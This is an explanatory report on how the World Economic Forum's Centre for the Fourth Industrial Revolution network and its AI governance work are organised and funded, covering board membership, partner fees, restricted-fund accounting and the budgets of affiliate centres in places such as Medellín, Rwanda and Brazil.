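# How the World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution and its AI work are funded and organised

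## What the centre is and who runs it

The World Economic Forum, the foundation best known for its annual meeting in Davos, has used the name Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR) since 2017 for its work on rules for new technologies such as AI, drones and blockchain. The phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution" comes from the Forum's founder, Klaus Schwab, who used it for the present wave of digital and biological technology. The C4IR name has covered both offices that the Forum staffs itself, starting with San Francisco, and a growing group of centres that ministries, universities and other local bodies run under an agreement with the Forum. The two kinds of centre have different funders, so any statement about C4IR's funding has to specify which kind it covers.

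### The foundation and its board

Schwab founded the Forum in 1971 as a not-for-profit foundation, and it still has that legal form, with its headquarters just outside Geneva. In 2015 the Swiss authorities also gave it the status of an international organisation for public-private cooperation, according to the World Economic Forum's *Our Institutional Framework*. Despite this status, the Forum has no member states, and it draws up its accounts under the Swiss Civil Code and its own statutes, according to the notes to its *Financial statements*. It also has no shareholders or voting members. The companies it calls members and partners pay an annual fee but own no part of the foundation. Partners pay more and take part in more of the work. Without ownership or votes, these companies have to influence the Forum in other ways, such as through a seat on the Board of Trustees.

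The Forum's leadership has changed almost completely since April 2025. Schwab resigned as chair that month, and the World Economic Forum (2025) announced that the vice-chairman, Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, would take over temporarily. By August, Larry Fink, who runs the asset manager BlackRock, and André Hoffmann, vice-chair of the drug company Roche, had replaced him as interim co-chairs. Børge Brende, the President and CEO, stepped down in February 2026. Hoffmann and Fink (2026), in *Press Statement from Co-Chairs André Hoffmann and Larry Fink*, named Alois Zwinggi as his interim successor and promised a search for a permanent one. Zwinggi signed the preface to the World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026), published in September, as President and CEO, without "interim".

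On 4 December 2026 the Forum's trustees voted unanimously to offer the chair to Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank and already a trustee. Lagarde leaves the bank on 7 February 2027 and will start at the Forum in the second half of March, according to Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026). Fink and Hoffmann stay on as co-chairs during the transition.

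The World Economic Forum's annual report lists 28 trustees, including the co-chairs. One of them, Thomas Buberl of the insurer AXA, had already left the board when the list appeared, according to Swissinfo's *Axa CEO Thomas Buberl leaves WEF board* (2026). Fifteen of the other 27 hold a post at a company, including two at BlackRock, Fink and Philipp Hildebrand. The rest come mainly from international bodies, governments and academia.

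Several trustees' companies work with individual C4IR centres, according to the partner lists in the World Economic Forum's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Network 2024–2025 Impact Report* (2026). The Indian centre's partners include Reliance Industries, which Mukesh Ambani chairs; Accenture, which Julie Sweet chairs and runs; and Siemens, which Jim Hagemann Snabe chairs. Marc Benioff's Salesforce is a partner of the centre in Medellín. Hoffmann's Roche works with the centres in Serbia and Telangana, and Bain & Company, where Orit Gadiesh is chair emeritus, works with the one in Viet Nam. The lists, which also include ministries, universities and the World Bank, are evidence of joint work with a local centre but don't prove that a company pays the Forum a partner's fee. Another trustee, Paula Ingabire, is Rwanda's minister for information technology, and her ministry hosts C4IR Rwanda.

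The Forum's safeguard against conflicts of interest is a rule, stated in its *Leadership and governance*, that trustees do not represent personal or professional interests in their board work. The Forum's accounts also treat trustees as related parties, meaning people and bodies so close to an organisation that its dealings with them call for disclosure. The Forum says it deals with related parties on ordinary commercial terms, except for agreements to cover the deficits of its sister foundations. The list of related parties includes the trustees but not the companies they run, so it does not show whether BlackRock or Accenture pays the Forum, or how much.

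### From one office to 24 centres

The Forum announced the San Francisco centre in October 2016. *Welcome to the Center for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Lashinsky, *Fortune*, 2016) counted it as the Forum's third office outside Geneva, after New York and Beijing. The Forum planned a staff of 50 to 60, according to Reuters' *World Economic Forum Launches San Francisco Tech Policy Center* (2016). The centre opened in 2017, and in 2018 the Forum added centres of its own in Japan, India and China.

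In January 2019 the Forum began to expand through affiliate centres, which local hosts run under an agreement with the Forum. Colombia, Israel and the United Arab Emirates launched the first ones. San Francisco, under Murat Sönmez, served as headquarters of the whole network. The World Economic Forum (2019) reported that more than 80 companies were engaged with the network, with Amazon Web Services, Netflix and Visa among the newest, alongside more than 20 governmental partners. Canada joined through the fellowship programme, in which governments, companies and universities send employees, called fellows, to work on C4IR projects. This contributed labour will not show up in a search for cash payments alone.

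By June 2026 the Forum counted 24 centres in 18 countries. Of these, 15 have opened since the start of 2024, five of them in January 2026 alone, and three of those five (in London, Paris and Abu Dhabi) have AI as their stated subject. The World Economic Forum gives the following launch years and host institutions, a host institution being the body that houses and runs a centre:

| Launched | Centres, with host institution in brackets |
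|---|---|
| 2018 | India (World Economic Forum) |
| 2019 | Israel (Israel Innovation Authority); United Arab Emirates (Dubai Future Foundation) |
| 2020 | Rwanda (Ministry of Information Communication Technology and Innovation); Saudi Arabia (King Abdulaziz City for Science and Technology) |
| 2021 | Azerbaijan (Ministry of Economy) |
| 2022 | Serbia (Government Office for IT and eGovernment) |
| 2023 | Malaysia (MyDIGITAL Corporation); Telangana, India (Telangana Life Sciences Foundation) |
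| 2024 | Korea (Gyeonggido Business and Science Accelerator); Medellín, Colombia (Ruta-N Corporation); Qatar (Ministry of Finance); Viet Nam (Ho Chi Minh City People's Committee); Space Futures, Saudi Arabia (Saudi Space Agency); Government Technology, Berlin (GovTech Campus Deutschland); Government Technology, Kyiv (Ministry of Digital Transformation) |
| 2025 | Oman (Ministry of Transport, Communications and Information Technology); Cyber Economics, Riyadh (Global Cybersecurity Forum); Industry and Technology, South Africa (University of Pretoria) |
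| 2026 | AI-Driven Innovation, London (Imperial College London); AI Excellence, Paris (VivaTech); Frontier Technologies, Abu Dhabi (Technology Innovation Institute); Intelligent Future, Abu Dhabi (Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence); Energy and Cyber Resilience, Andhra Pradesh, India (Government of Andhra Pradesh) |

The table lists only centres that were in the network in 2026, so it cannot be used to count the centres in any earlier year. For example, Colombia was one of the first three countries to join, but its present centre, in Medellín, dates from 2024.

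### Forum-run centres and affiliate centres

A Forum-run centre is an office of the World Economic Forum, staffed by Forum employees, and the Forum's budget covers their salaries and the rent. An affiliate centre depends on its host institution for both. In its published terms for joining, the Forum offers new affiliates access to expert networks, strategic guidance, examples of good practice and the use of its brand. Both sides also commit to "shared resources for joint initiatives". The Forum promises no grant towards running costs in these terms, but they are a short public invitation, and the agreement with a particular host may contain more.

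The World Economic Forum's consolidated accounts include the figures of every entity it controls. The group now consists of the Geneva foundation, World Economic Forum LLC in the United States, World Economic Forum Japan and three sister foundations. It includes no host institution of an affiliate centre, so the Serbian government's spending on C4IR Serbia does not appear in the Forum's accounts unless some of that money is paid to the Forum.

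The World Economic Forum itself hosts the India centre, so that centre is not "independent", as the Forum now describes all 24 centres. In its annual report, the Forum describes an India Liaison Office that appears to be the same operation, with a team of 15 and the same founding year, 2018. If centres are classified by who employs their staff, the Forum still runs the India centre, and there are 23 affiliate centres.

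Japan and China are no longer on the list of 24. In Japan the Forum works through World Economic Forum Japan, a legal entity it registered in 2019. In China it has a representative office in Beijing, which recently turned 20 and is about a decade older than C4IR. Both offices are part of the Forum and still work on AI, but the Forum doesn't mention C4IR in its latest descriptions of them.

San Francisco, where C4IR began, is not among the 24 either. The office there belongs to World Economic Forum LLC, the company under which the Forum's annual report lists its New York and San Francisco offices and no others. The company is older than C4IR and has had a pension plan since January 2014, according to the plan's return for 2024 on the US Department of Labor's *Annual Return/Report of Employee Benefit Plan* (2025). The return gives a New York address and lists 129 active participants at the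 end of 2024, which is a rough guide to the size of the Forum's American staff. It does not show how many work in each city.

The Forum has consolidated the company since 1 January 2017. That was the first year for which it prepared consolidated accounts, so the date is not evidence of a link with the opening of C4IR. Consolidation matters when working out what the San Francisco office costs, because the Forum adds the company's income and expenses to its own in full and removes payments between the two. A transfer from Geneva to the American company therefore does not appear in the consolidated totals.

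### Where C4IR sits in 2026

The Forum divides its work on particular subjects among 11 units that it also calls centres, such as the Centre for Cybersecurity and the Centre for Health and Healthcare. C4IR is no longer one of these units. The Forum now lists the affiliate centres, as the Fourth Industrial Revolution Network (4IR Network), under the Centre for Frontier Technologies and Innovation, alongside its programmes on space, quantum computing and robotics. A separate Centre for AI Excellence, headed by Cathy Li, handles most of the work on AI governance.

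This looks more like a change of name and a division of tasks than a closure. An older World Economic Forum biography, *Jeremy Jurgens*, lists Jurgens, a managing director of the Forum, as head of C4IR. The author's note to a later article, *The myth of AI sovereignty*, lists him as head of the Centre for Frontier Technologies and Innovation and says his duties include overseeing the 4IR centres.

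It is less clear who leads the 4IR Network from day to day, because the Forum's published list of senior staff includes no head of the network. Sebastian Buckup more clearly held the job when he oversaw the affiliate centres as co-head of C4IR, but he now leads the Centre for Nature and Climate, according to the World Economic Forum's *Sebastian Buckup*. In 2026 Manju George, Head of Strategy and Impact for the 4IR Network, and Maroun Kairouz signed the foreword to the network's report. Kairouz runs the Centre for Regions, Trade and Geopolitics and oversees the Forum's dealings with the public sector, according to the World Economic Forum's *Maroun Kairouz*. He may have signed because so many of the hosts are ministries and state agencies. On the available evidence, Jurgens is the senior executive responsible, and George is the most senior person with the network in her title.

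### Three flows of money

This structure has three sources of funding. First, companies pay annual fees to the Forum, which had a record 973 partners in the year to June 2026. These fees help pay for the Forum-run offices, the Centre for AI Excellence and the staff who look after the 4IR Network. Second, donors give the Forum money for a stated purpose. The Forum records these gifts as restricted funds and counts them as income only up to the amount it spent on the project that year, so a large gift can take several years to appear in full. Third, host institutions and other local backers pay directly for work at the affiliate centres, so this money need not pass through Geneva. For example, the state government covered 85% of the cost when C4IR Telangana designed a course to prepare students for jobs in the life sciences industry.

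## What the Forum's accounts and fee reports show about company money

Companies are the Forum's main source of income. In the year to June 2025, members and partners paid CHF 286.7 million in annual fees, 61% of the Forum's total income, and charges for attending meetings brought in another 8%. The accounts show how far the Forum as a whole depends on companies, but not how much of this money went to C4IR or to AI. Press reports give a rough idea of what each company pays.

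### Income by source

The table compares two years from the five-year summary in the World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025).

| Source of income | Year to June 2021 (CHF million) | Share | Year to June 2025 (CHF million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership and membership | 240.7 | 76% | 286.7 | 61% |
| Participation fees | 0 | 0% | 39.6 | 8% |
| Restricted funds | 37.4 | 12% | 61.1 | 13% |
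| Other | 37.3 | 12% | 81.0 | 17% |
| Total | 315.5 | 100% | 468.5 | 100% |

The drop from 76% to 61% makes the move away from company fees look bigger than it was. The pandemic stopped the Forum from meeting in Davos in January 2021, so it had no participation fees that year. Participation fees returned in the year to June 2022, at CHF 28.9 million, and the share of income from partnership and membership fees fell to 65%. That share fell by only four more points over the next three years. Annual and participation fees together made up 76% of income in 2021, 73% in 2022 and 70% in 2025.

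Even the 70% only approximates the share that companies contribute. Some of the people who pay to attend meetings may come from outside business, which would make the true share lower. It could also be higher, because companies can give restricted funds, which the accounts do not split by type of donor.

Annual fees grew by 19% between 2021 and 2025, but their share of income fell because restricted funds grew by 64% and "other" income more than doubled. "Other" is now the second-largest source of income, and the accounts do not break it down. Part of it may be investment income, since the Forum held CHF 390 million in financial assets in June 2025 and records a gain when it sells securities at a profit.

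### What partnership offers

The Forum has several tiers of partners. Strategic partners, the top tier, help shape its industry, regional and global agendas, according to the World Economic Forum's *Strategic Partners*. That page gives their number as 100, but the text is probably old. The World Economic Forum's *Our core functions* gives 120 for 2023, as does a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times in November 2024. Strategic partner associates, a second tier, get "privileged access" to the Forum's networks and experts, according to the World Economic Forum's *Strategic Partner Associate*. The Forum describes the two tiers so similarly that it is hard to tell what a company gives up by choosing the second.

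Ordinary partners and associate partners make up most of the rest. According to an older description of the tiers, a partner could join up to three "platforms", the World Economic Forum's earlier name for programmes on a single subject. One of these was "Shaping the Future of Technology Governance: Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". Partners send their chief executive, chair or another board-level executive to help steer the work. Associate partners take part in the Forum's communities, which are standing groups of people from the same industry, region or profession.

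The Forum now organises this work by centre, and the World Economic Forum's *Our Partners* says that partners "engage in Centres". Under both this arrangement and the earlier one, a company that pays the fee can choose its subjects, but the accounts do not divide the fee by subject. Fees from a chip maker that joined only for the AI work and a food company that ignores AI would appear in the same line of income.

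Some companies pay the Forum without being partners, so any calculation of what the average partner pays has to account for them. According to the World Economic Forum's *Join us*, they include ordinary members, digital members (who get online briefings and research tools) and small companies, which have their own membership.

### What companies pay

The World Economic Forum's sign-up page for organisations, *Get your organization involved, help shape the future*, lists five benefits of partnership but no prices, so most of the available figures come from the press. In January 2020, Swissinfo's *Ten questions about the World Economic Forum* gave a range of annual fees in francs, and Lake (2026), in *Inside Davos' pricey power club*, gave one in dollars. Both also reported the price of a Davos badge, which a company has to buy for each person it sends. The table lists these prices with others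 from the Financial Times report.

| Charge | Reported price | Date and source |
|---|---|---|
| Annual fee, lowest to highest | CHF 60,000 to 600,000 | January 2020, Swissinfo |
| Annual fee, lowest to highest | About $75,000 to $758,000 | January 2026, Lake |
| Full Davos badge | About CHF 25,000 | January 2020, Swissinfo |
| Full Davos badge | CHF 27,000 | November 2024, The Irish Times |
| Full Davos badge | Up to $35,000 | Price for 2025, Lake |
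| Second-tier Davos badge | CHF 1,000, up from CHF 100 | Price for 2025, The Irish Times |
| Meeting space for the Davos week | About CHF 150,000 | Price for 2025, The Irish Times |
| Up to ten company panels on the Davos app | CHF 45,000 | Proposal for 2025, The Irish Times |

The two ranges of annual fees probably come from the same price list. At the January 2026 rate of about $1.26 to the franc, CHF 60,000 and CHF 600,000 convert to $76,000 and $756,000. Lake also attributes the dollar figures to earlier Forum disclosures and academic studies. The higher number in dollars is therefore not evidence that the Forum raised its fees, and its 2026 fees may differ from those in both reports.

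The accounts can be used to check these prices. The Forum had 925 partners in June 2025. Dividing the year's CHF 286.7 million in partnership and membership income by 925 gives about CHF 310,000 each. This is a rough upper limit on the average partner's fee, because part of the income came from members who are not partners. The number of partners grew by 5% during the year, so using the year's average of about 903 raises the limit to CHF 318,000.

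A better estimate excludes the members' money. Swissinfo reported that partners paid more than CHF 240 million and members more than CHF 27 million, so members supplied about a tenth of the total. If their share was the same in 2025, the average partner paid about CHF 280,000, which is well within the reported range. The same article attributes the whole CHF 240 million to 100 large multinationals. That cannot be right if the top fee was CHF 600,000, because 100 companies would have paid at most CHF 60 million. Most of the money must then have come from partners in the lower tiers.

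By the same arithmetic, the Forum does not seem to depend heavily on its top tier. At CHF 600,000 each, 120 strategic partners would pay CHF 72 million a year, a quarter of all annual fees and about 15% of total income. One strategic partner's fee would be just over a thousandth of total income, so a company that threatened to leave over a report on AI would have little financial leverage over the Forum as a whole. Several companies acting together might have more, and a company may matter more to a single programme that it also supports in other ways.

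Most of the recent growth in fee income came from new partners. The number of partners rose from 845 in 2023 to 925 in 2025, while fee income per partner barely changed, from CHF 313,000 to CHF 310,000. The largest group of newcomers in 2023 was more than 80 associate partners, many of them young companies that had already worked with the Forum through the Global Innovators programme. The number of partners grew by another 5% in the year to June 2026, according to the Forum's *Stakeholder metrics and disclosures*.

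### Davos badges and other charges

An annual fee generally gives a company the right to send a few executives to Davos, but the company still has to buy their badges. Lake reports that companies that pay more also get more visibility and closer contact with governments, including places on panels, invitations to closed-door roundtables and small discussions with officials. Companies also spend money at Davos that does not go to the Forum. In 2026, for example, Microsoft and McKinsey were among the companies that paid up to $1 million each to sponsor a venue for US government officials.

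The participation fees for the year to June 2025 equal the price of about 1,470 full badges at CHF 27,000 each, enough for half of the nearly 3,000 people who attended Davos that January. That share is plausible because the Forum invites politicians, journalists and activists as well as executives. The number of full-price badges was probably lower, since the total may also include cheaper badges and fees for other meetings.

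The new charges for 2025 annoyed some sponsors. An executive at a large sponsor told the Financial Times that the changes felt like "a cash grab". The second-tier badge gives access to parts of the meeting but not to the main conference centre. Its price rose tenfold, and the Forum planned to sell it to more companies than before. A spokesperson responded that the Forum provided the badges, offices and company-run sessions "at cost".

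The accounts for that year do not show a large gain. Participation fees rose by only CHF 0.6 million, to 39.6 million, and "other" income fell slightly. Partnership and membership income rose by CHF 15.3 million, or just under 6%, close to the growth in the number of partners. The new charges either brought in little money or replaced income that the Forum would have earned anyway. This fits the Forum's answer better than the sponsor's complaint, though it doesn't prove that the Forum charged no more than its costs.

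Swiss taxpayers also support the Davos meeting. Swissinfo put the cost of the military deployment in 2020 at about CHF 32 million and the cost of additional security at CHF 9 million. The Forum paid CHF 2.25 million of the additional security cost, and federal, cantonal and local authorities paid the rest. Company fees therefore cover a smaller share of the meeting's full cost than a reader would conclude from the Forum's accounts alone.

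### How the Forum books restricted funds

When a company pays its annual fee in advance, the Forum counts the part for the next financial year as income in that year. It counts gifts for a stated purpose, called restricted funds, as income only as it spends them. The Forum kept this rule for restricted funds in its accounts for the year to June 2026, according to the notes to those accounts.

Suppose that a foundation gives the Forum CHF 6 million for a three-year project on AI in hospitals, and pays the whole sum at the start. The Forum first places the CHF 6 million on its balance sheet as restricted funds. If it spends CHF 1 million on the project in the first year, it moves CHF 1 million from the balance sheet to income, and CHF 5 million stays behind. It repeats this step each year until the money runs out:

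| Year | Spent on the project (CHF million) | Counted as income (CHF million) | Left on the balance sheet (CHF million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The amount a donor announces can therefore differ widely from the income the Forum reports for the same year. In this example, the foundation would announce CHF 6 million, while the Forum would report CHF 1 million. Adding the two figures would count the first million twice. When an institution's gift has no such conditions, the Forum records the full amount in the year the donor commits to it in writing, even if the cash arrives later.

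This rule makes it possible to estimate how much new restricted money the Forum received. In the year to June 2025, the Forum counted CHF 61.1 million of this money as income, and unspent restricted funds rose from CHF 45.6 million to CHF 47.8 million. New gifts must therefore have come to about CHF 63 million, the sum of the spending and the increase in unspent funds, leaving aside refunds and currency effects. Over the four years from July 2021, the same method gives about CHF 226 million in new money, of which the Forum spent CHF 207 million.

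The rule also means that the Forum spent at most CHF 61.1 million from restricted gifts on AI in the year to June 2025, or 13% of its total spending. The actual amount was probably far smaller, because restricted funds support work on many subjects. The World Economic Forum's *The Power of Partnerships* (2022) describes the grant-funded programmes as a group, presents them as a way to tackle complex global problems and thanks their donors.

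### No separate budget for C4IR or AI

The consolidated accounts divide spending by type of cost. In the year to June 2025 the Forum spent CHF 212.0 million on staff, CHF 256.0 million on offices and activities, and CHF 0.5 million on restructuring. The accounts have no line for C4IR, AI or any of the Forum's other centres, so they do not show how much the Forum spends on AI governance or what share of a partner's fee went to that work.

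Dividing the Forum's staff costs by its 1,089 employees in June 2025 gives an average of about CHF 195,000 each, including social contributions. At that average, a team of 20 would cost roughly CHF 4 million a year before travel, events and rent, though pay in Geneva and Mumbai is likely to differ a great deal. Staff in the regional and industry teams may also spend part of their time on AI, and even an exact headcount for the Centre for AI Excellence would give only part of the cost.

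This lack of detail supports the criticism that the Forum's finances are opaque. The accounts omit the centres' budgets, the names of donors and the revenue from each partnership tier. They also make it hard to tell whether the Forum runs a surplus, because its expenses matched its revenue to the nearest thousand francs in each of the four years to June 2025. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The Forum most likely moves money into or out of reserves or provisions before it closes the books, but the published summary does not show such transfers.

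The Forum answers by pointing to its financial controls. It prepares its accounts under Swiss GAAP FER, a set of Swiss accounting standards, and has a statutory audit and an audit and risk committee made up of trustees. It also reports that in the year to June 2026 it improved its budget monitoring, its checks on accounting data and its handling of "direct funding", its balance-sheet term for restricted funds. These measures are a reason to trust the totals, but they don't resolve the complaint about detail, because an auditor can confirm that the Forum spent CHF 468.5 million without anyone outside learning how much of it went to AI.

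José María Figueres resigned as the Forum's chief executive in October 2004 over more than $900,000 in undeclared consultancy fees from the French telecoms company Alcatel, according to the Wikipedia article *World Economic Forum*. The case sometimes comes up in the debate about company money at the Forum, but it concerned one executive's private income. It is evidence of weak disclosure rules at the time and has little bearing on the accounts of the 2020s.

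American tax records might give more detail. Most American charities have to file a public return, Form 990, that lists their income, spending and highest salaries. The Forum describes World Economic Forum LLC as a not-for-profit organisation, so the company may file one. A return would separate the American offices' finances from the rest of the group's, but it would still combine New York with San Francisco, and C4IR with the Forum's other American work, unless the company chose to describe its programmes one by one.

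## What government and donor records show about the affiliate centres

Government and donor records suggest that the host institution is the main funder of an affiliate centre, while outside donors pay for particular projects. The fullest record is from Medellín, which set aside 5.19 billion pesos (about $1.3 million) for its centre for the second half of 2025. For most other centres, the records give a legal basis or the size of one grant, but no annual budget. The records also show that these arrangements often end. Of the 16 affiliate centres in the World Economic Forum's *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Network 2022-2023* (2024), only eight were still in the network in June 2026 with the same host and launch date.

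### Agreements and legal status

Sebastian Buckup, who then helped to run the network, said in ACI Medellín's *The Center for the Fourth Industrial Revolution for Colombia is once again* that setting up an affiliate centre takes about nine months because the partners have to work out its mission and focus. He described the Forum's contribution as expertise and a platform for working with other members. The Forum signed a collaboration agreement with Medellín's innovation agency, Ruta N, in September 2024, according to the agency's *Reporte 2025 de articulación del C4IR Medellín* (2025).

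Several affiliate centres are units of a government body rather than separate organisations. Azerbaijan's president created that country's centre by decree in January 2021 and placed it under the Ministry of Economy, according to the World Economic Forum. Israel's centre is based on a government resolution and operates inside the International Division of the Israel Innovation Authority. In 2023 the Medellín centre was a directorate of its host, Ruta N, according to Ruta N's *Formato Único Acta de Informe de Gestión* (2024). When a centre is a department of its host, the host's budget can include the centre's salaries and rent without listing them separately, which may explain why figures are so scarce.

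The Forum has accepted different ways of paying for a centre. In 2019 the South African government planned for industry and a public research council, the CSIR, to share the cost of the local centre's projects. It invited multinationals to a breakfast in Pretoria to find out whether they would contribute, according to Engineering News' *South Africa and World Economic Forum announce intention to establish 4IR Affiliate*. The founders of Brazil's centre promised that companies would pay all of its costs.

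### Medellín's budget

Ruta N is a non-profit corporation whose members are the city, the city's utility company EPM and the telecoms company UNE. On 20 June 2025 it asked the city for 26.7 billion pesos for three projects. According to the city government's specification for the work, *Innovación como motor del desarrollo económico del Distrito* (Alcaldía de Medellín, 2025), the city approved the full amount on 8 July, including a fifth for "consolidating" the centre. About 63% of the centre's share came from EPM's surpluses and the rest from a fund tied to the local business tax.

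In return for its funding, the city required the centre to arrange three alliances with outside organisations by December, report on its work with the Forum and the other centres, and map AI tools that could help with urban planning. A joint committee was to check progress every month.

The 5.19 billion pesos is the closest thing in any affiliate centre's records to a core budget, meaning money for staff and general running costs. But the city did not break it down into salaries, travel and other costs. The figure covers six months, so doubling it gives only a rough estimate of a year's spending.

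### Whether hosts pay the Forum a fee

These records do not settle whether hosts pay the Forum to join the network. Medellín's budget contains no line for a fee, and the city lists the Forum as an ally rather than a supplier. But the budget does not itemise the centre's costs, so the total could still include a fee.

There is also weak evidence that some hosts pay. In its January 2024 report, the World Economic Forum thanked the "Business Partners and Innovators" of C4IR. Most of those named are companies, such as Accenture and Microsoft, but the list also includes the Azerbaijani government, the Dubai Future Foundation, the Israel Innovation Authority, Saudi Arabia's King Abdulaziz City for Science and Technology, Malaysia's MyDIGITAL Corporation and the Serbian government's IT office. Each of these either hosts a centre or oversees the ministry that hosts one.

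These hosts may be on the list because they pay a partner's fee, as many of the companies do, or the Forum may have included them as a courtesy. The Forum gives no amounts and does not say what a host must do to count as a business partner. A signed agreement or a host's payment records would show whether hosts pay a fee or join for free, but neither is available.

### Core budgets and project money

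Most of the published figures are for project money, which stops when the project ends. For example, the Telangana government paid 85% of the cost of a pilot life sciences course for 140 students. The World Economic Forum does not say who paid the other 15%. The payment also does not show who covers the salaries of the centre's staff, although the state government is the most likely source because the host foundation belongs to it.

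The centre in Kyiv, hosted by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, built GovTech Ocean, an online database of more than 250 digital tools and services in Ukraine's public sector. The Swiss-Ukrainian programme EGAP supported the database, which is evidence that foreign money went to that project, but not that Switzerland pays for the centre itself. Similarly, the German development agency GIZ worked with Rwanda's centre on a national AI policy but may not have paid the centre's running costs.

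### Rwanda: a ministry and a large donor

The Forum and Rwanda signed their agreement in January 2020, but the centre did not open until 31 March 2022, according to the World Economic Forum's *C4IR Rwanda*. The Forum's *Rwanda Launches Centre for Fourth Industrial Revolution, Joins Global Network* (2022) reports that Rwanda's information technology ministry hosts the centre, which by its opening had already played a leading part in writing the country's data protection law and was helping to design the AI policy. The finished policy gave the centre further work, including an annual index of the country's readiness for AI.

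In April 2025 the Gates Foundation promised up to $7.5 million over three years for an AI Scaling Hub. The centre would host the hub, a programme to bring tested AI tools into wide use in health, farming and education. Paula Ingabire, the minister and Forum trustee, signed for Rwanda (Sugira, 2025, *Rwanda signs $7.5m deal with Gates Foundation to launch AI hub*).

The Gates Foundation's *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2025) records a grant of $7,374,838 to the centre, committed in November 2025 for 34 months. The amount and period are so close to those in the April promise that this is almost certainly the same money, and adding the two figures would count it twice.

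In October 2025 Yves Iradukunda, a minister of state in the same ministry, told senators that funding for the hub had reached $17.5 million, or about 25 billion Rwandan francs. The New Times' *Key projects as Rwanda’s AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* (2025) attributes all of it to the Gates Foundation, but the November grant of $7.4 million covers only 42% of that sum. The foundation may be paying the other $10.1 million through separate grants, perhaps to other organisations, or the minister may have included money the foundation had discussed but not yet committed. The 25 billion francs is therefore best treated as the government's figure for the whole programme, and the $7.4 million as the confirmed grant to the centre.

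The grant averages about $2.6 million a year, roughly the annual rate of Medellín's payment. Unlike that payment, it is for projects, and some of the hub's budget will go to local start-ups. The planned projects include an AI system that helps nurses and midwives read ultrasound scans and another that marks primary school tests. A centre can spend heavily on such projects and still depend on its ministry for an office and permanent staff. The public figures do not show how much the ministry contributes.

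### Brazil: private money and public founders

The governor of São Paulo, João Doria, announced Brazil's centre in August 2019. The state's economic development secretary, Patrícia Ellen, said the centre would be entirely privately funded, Informe Manaus (2019) reported. The state government, the federal Ministry of Economy and the Forum founded the centre, and the Institute for Technological Research (IPT), a public institute in São Paulo, hosted it.

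The plan became more specific at Davos in January 2020. According to ABES (2020), the Brazilian software industry association, companies would finance the centre's activities and lend it employees to form a mixed team, a model that ABES said the Forum already used. The World Economic Forum later listed AstraZeneca, the pulp producer Bracell, the power company Eletrobras, Meta and Qualcomm among the centre's partners, alongside the federal industry ministry and other public bodies.

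The amount those companies gave is unknown. Neither the two announcements nor the Forum's descriptions of the centre include a figure, and the value of employees on loan might not be recorded as a payment. It is doubtful that the centre was ever wholly private in practice. Its headquarters were at a public institute, and an early project, a trial of ways to help smaller manufacturers adopt new technology, was part of a federal government programme. The description "100% private" could still be accurate if it referred only to cash for the centre's own activities.

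The centre ran from April 2020 to March 2024, according to the World Economic Forum's *C4IR Brazil*, which gives no reason for its closure. It lasted exactly four years, which would fit a fixed-term agreement that nobody renewed. Both founding governments had also left office by then, and the Ministry of Economy had ceased to exist in January 2023. A new government may have had less interest in its predecessor's project, or the companies may have stopped paying, but there is no direct evidence for either.

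The centres in Rwanda and Brazil differed in their institutional support as well as their funding sources. Rwanda's was permanently based in a ministry that used its work and later helped it attract a large donor. Brazil's relied on several companies continuing to contribute and two governments staying interested. This reliance may have made it easier to close, although two cases cannot show that public hosting is generally safer.

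### The hosts that joined in 2026

The five centres launched in January 2026 have different kinds of hosts. Imperial College London is a university, and VivaTech runs a large technology fair in Paris. The Technology Innovation Institute and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) are state-backed research bodies in Abu Dhabi. The fifth is the state government of Andhra Pradesh in India. The World Economic Forum describes each centre's mission in its report but gives no budgets.

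Some of these hosts have a direct interest in the spread of AI. MBZUAI carries out advanced AI research, and VivaTech's business depends on technology companies coming to its fair. Maurice Lévy, VivaTech's co-president, also chairs the Paris centre. The stated aims of the London, Paris and MBZUAI centres include wider adoption of AI, and the last two also aim to make their regions more competitive. The centres can still do useful work on safety or regulation, but their hosts have reasons to prefer rules that encourage adoption.

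### Which centres have gone

In January 2024 the Forum said its network had grown to 19 centres. Its report profiled 18 of them. The other was probably San Francisco, which the report names as the Forum's first centre. Eight affiliate centres and the India centre, which the Forum runs itself, were still in the network in June 2026 with the same host and launch year. The table lists the other nine profiled centres.

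| Centre in the January 2024 report | Host or founder | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | IPT | Closed in March 2024 |
| Colombia | Ruta N | Re-established in 2024 as the Medellín centre |
| South Africa | CSIR | Active until 2023; a new centre opened at the University of Pretoria in 2025 |
| Türkiye | MESS, an employers' association | Active until 2023 |
| Japan | World Economic Forum | No longer listed; the Forum still has a Japanese entity |
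| Kazakhstan | Tech Hub of the Astana International Financial Center | No longer listed; reason unknown |
| HUB Ocean | Aker, a Norwegian investment company | No longer listed; reason unknown |
| Centre for Trustworthy Technology, Texas | Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | No longer listed; reason unknown |
| US Center for Advanced Manufacturing, Michigan | Automation Alley, a business association | No longer listed; reason unknown |

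Three of the last four centres probably left recently. A map in Ruta N's 2025 report still shows Kazakhstan, Austin and Michigan as part of the network. It also includes Oman, which joined in 2025, so it is not simply an old map. If the map was accurate, these three centres left between 2025 and June 2026.

A centre can leave the network without closing. Automation Alley, for example, is an association with its own programmes for manufacturers, and it could continue that work without the Forum's name. HUB Ocean and the Centre for Trustworthy Technology could also continue under their own names. The Forum's list shows only that these centres no longer belong to the network, not whether they chose to leave, stopped meeting the Forum's conditions or ran out of money.

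Of the 16 affiliate centres, 12 had hosts that belonged to the state or worked closely with it, and eight of those remain. The other four had private hosts (MESS, Aker, the McGovern Foundation and Automation Alley), and none remains. The group is small, and private hosts may have left because they gained too little from the Forum rather than because they could not pay. Still, the pattern is evidence against the idea that private backing makes a centre more likely to last.

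### Independence and survival

Hosts present their closeness to government as an advantage. Ruta N argues in its 2025 report that a host with local knowledge and contacts gives the centre a firm base and helps it turn the Forum's ideas into results. Serbia's centre offers some support for this view. According to the World Economic Forum, it led a reform that replaced paper sick leave forms with electronic records, and coordinated the new law, its regulations and the computer system. The centre's host is the government's own IT office, which gave it access that an outside research group would have struggled to get.

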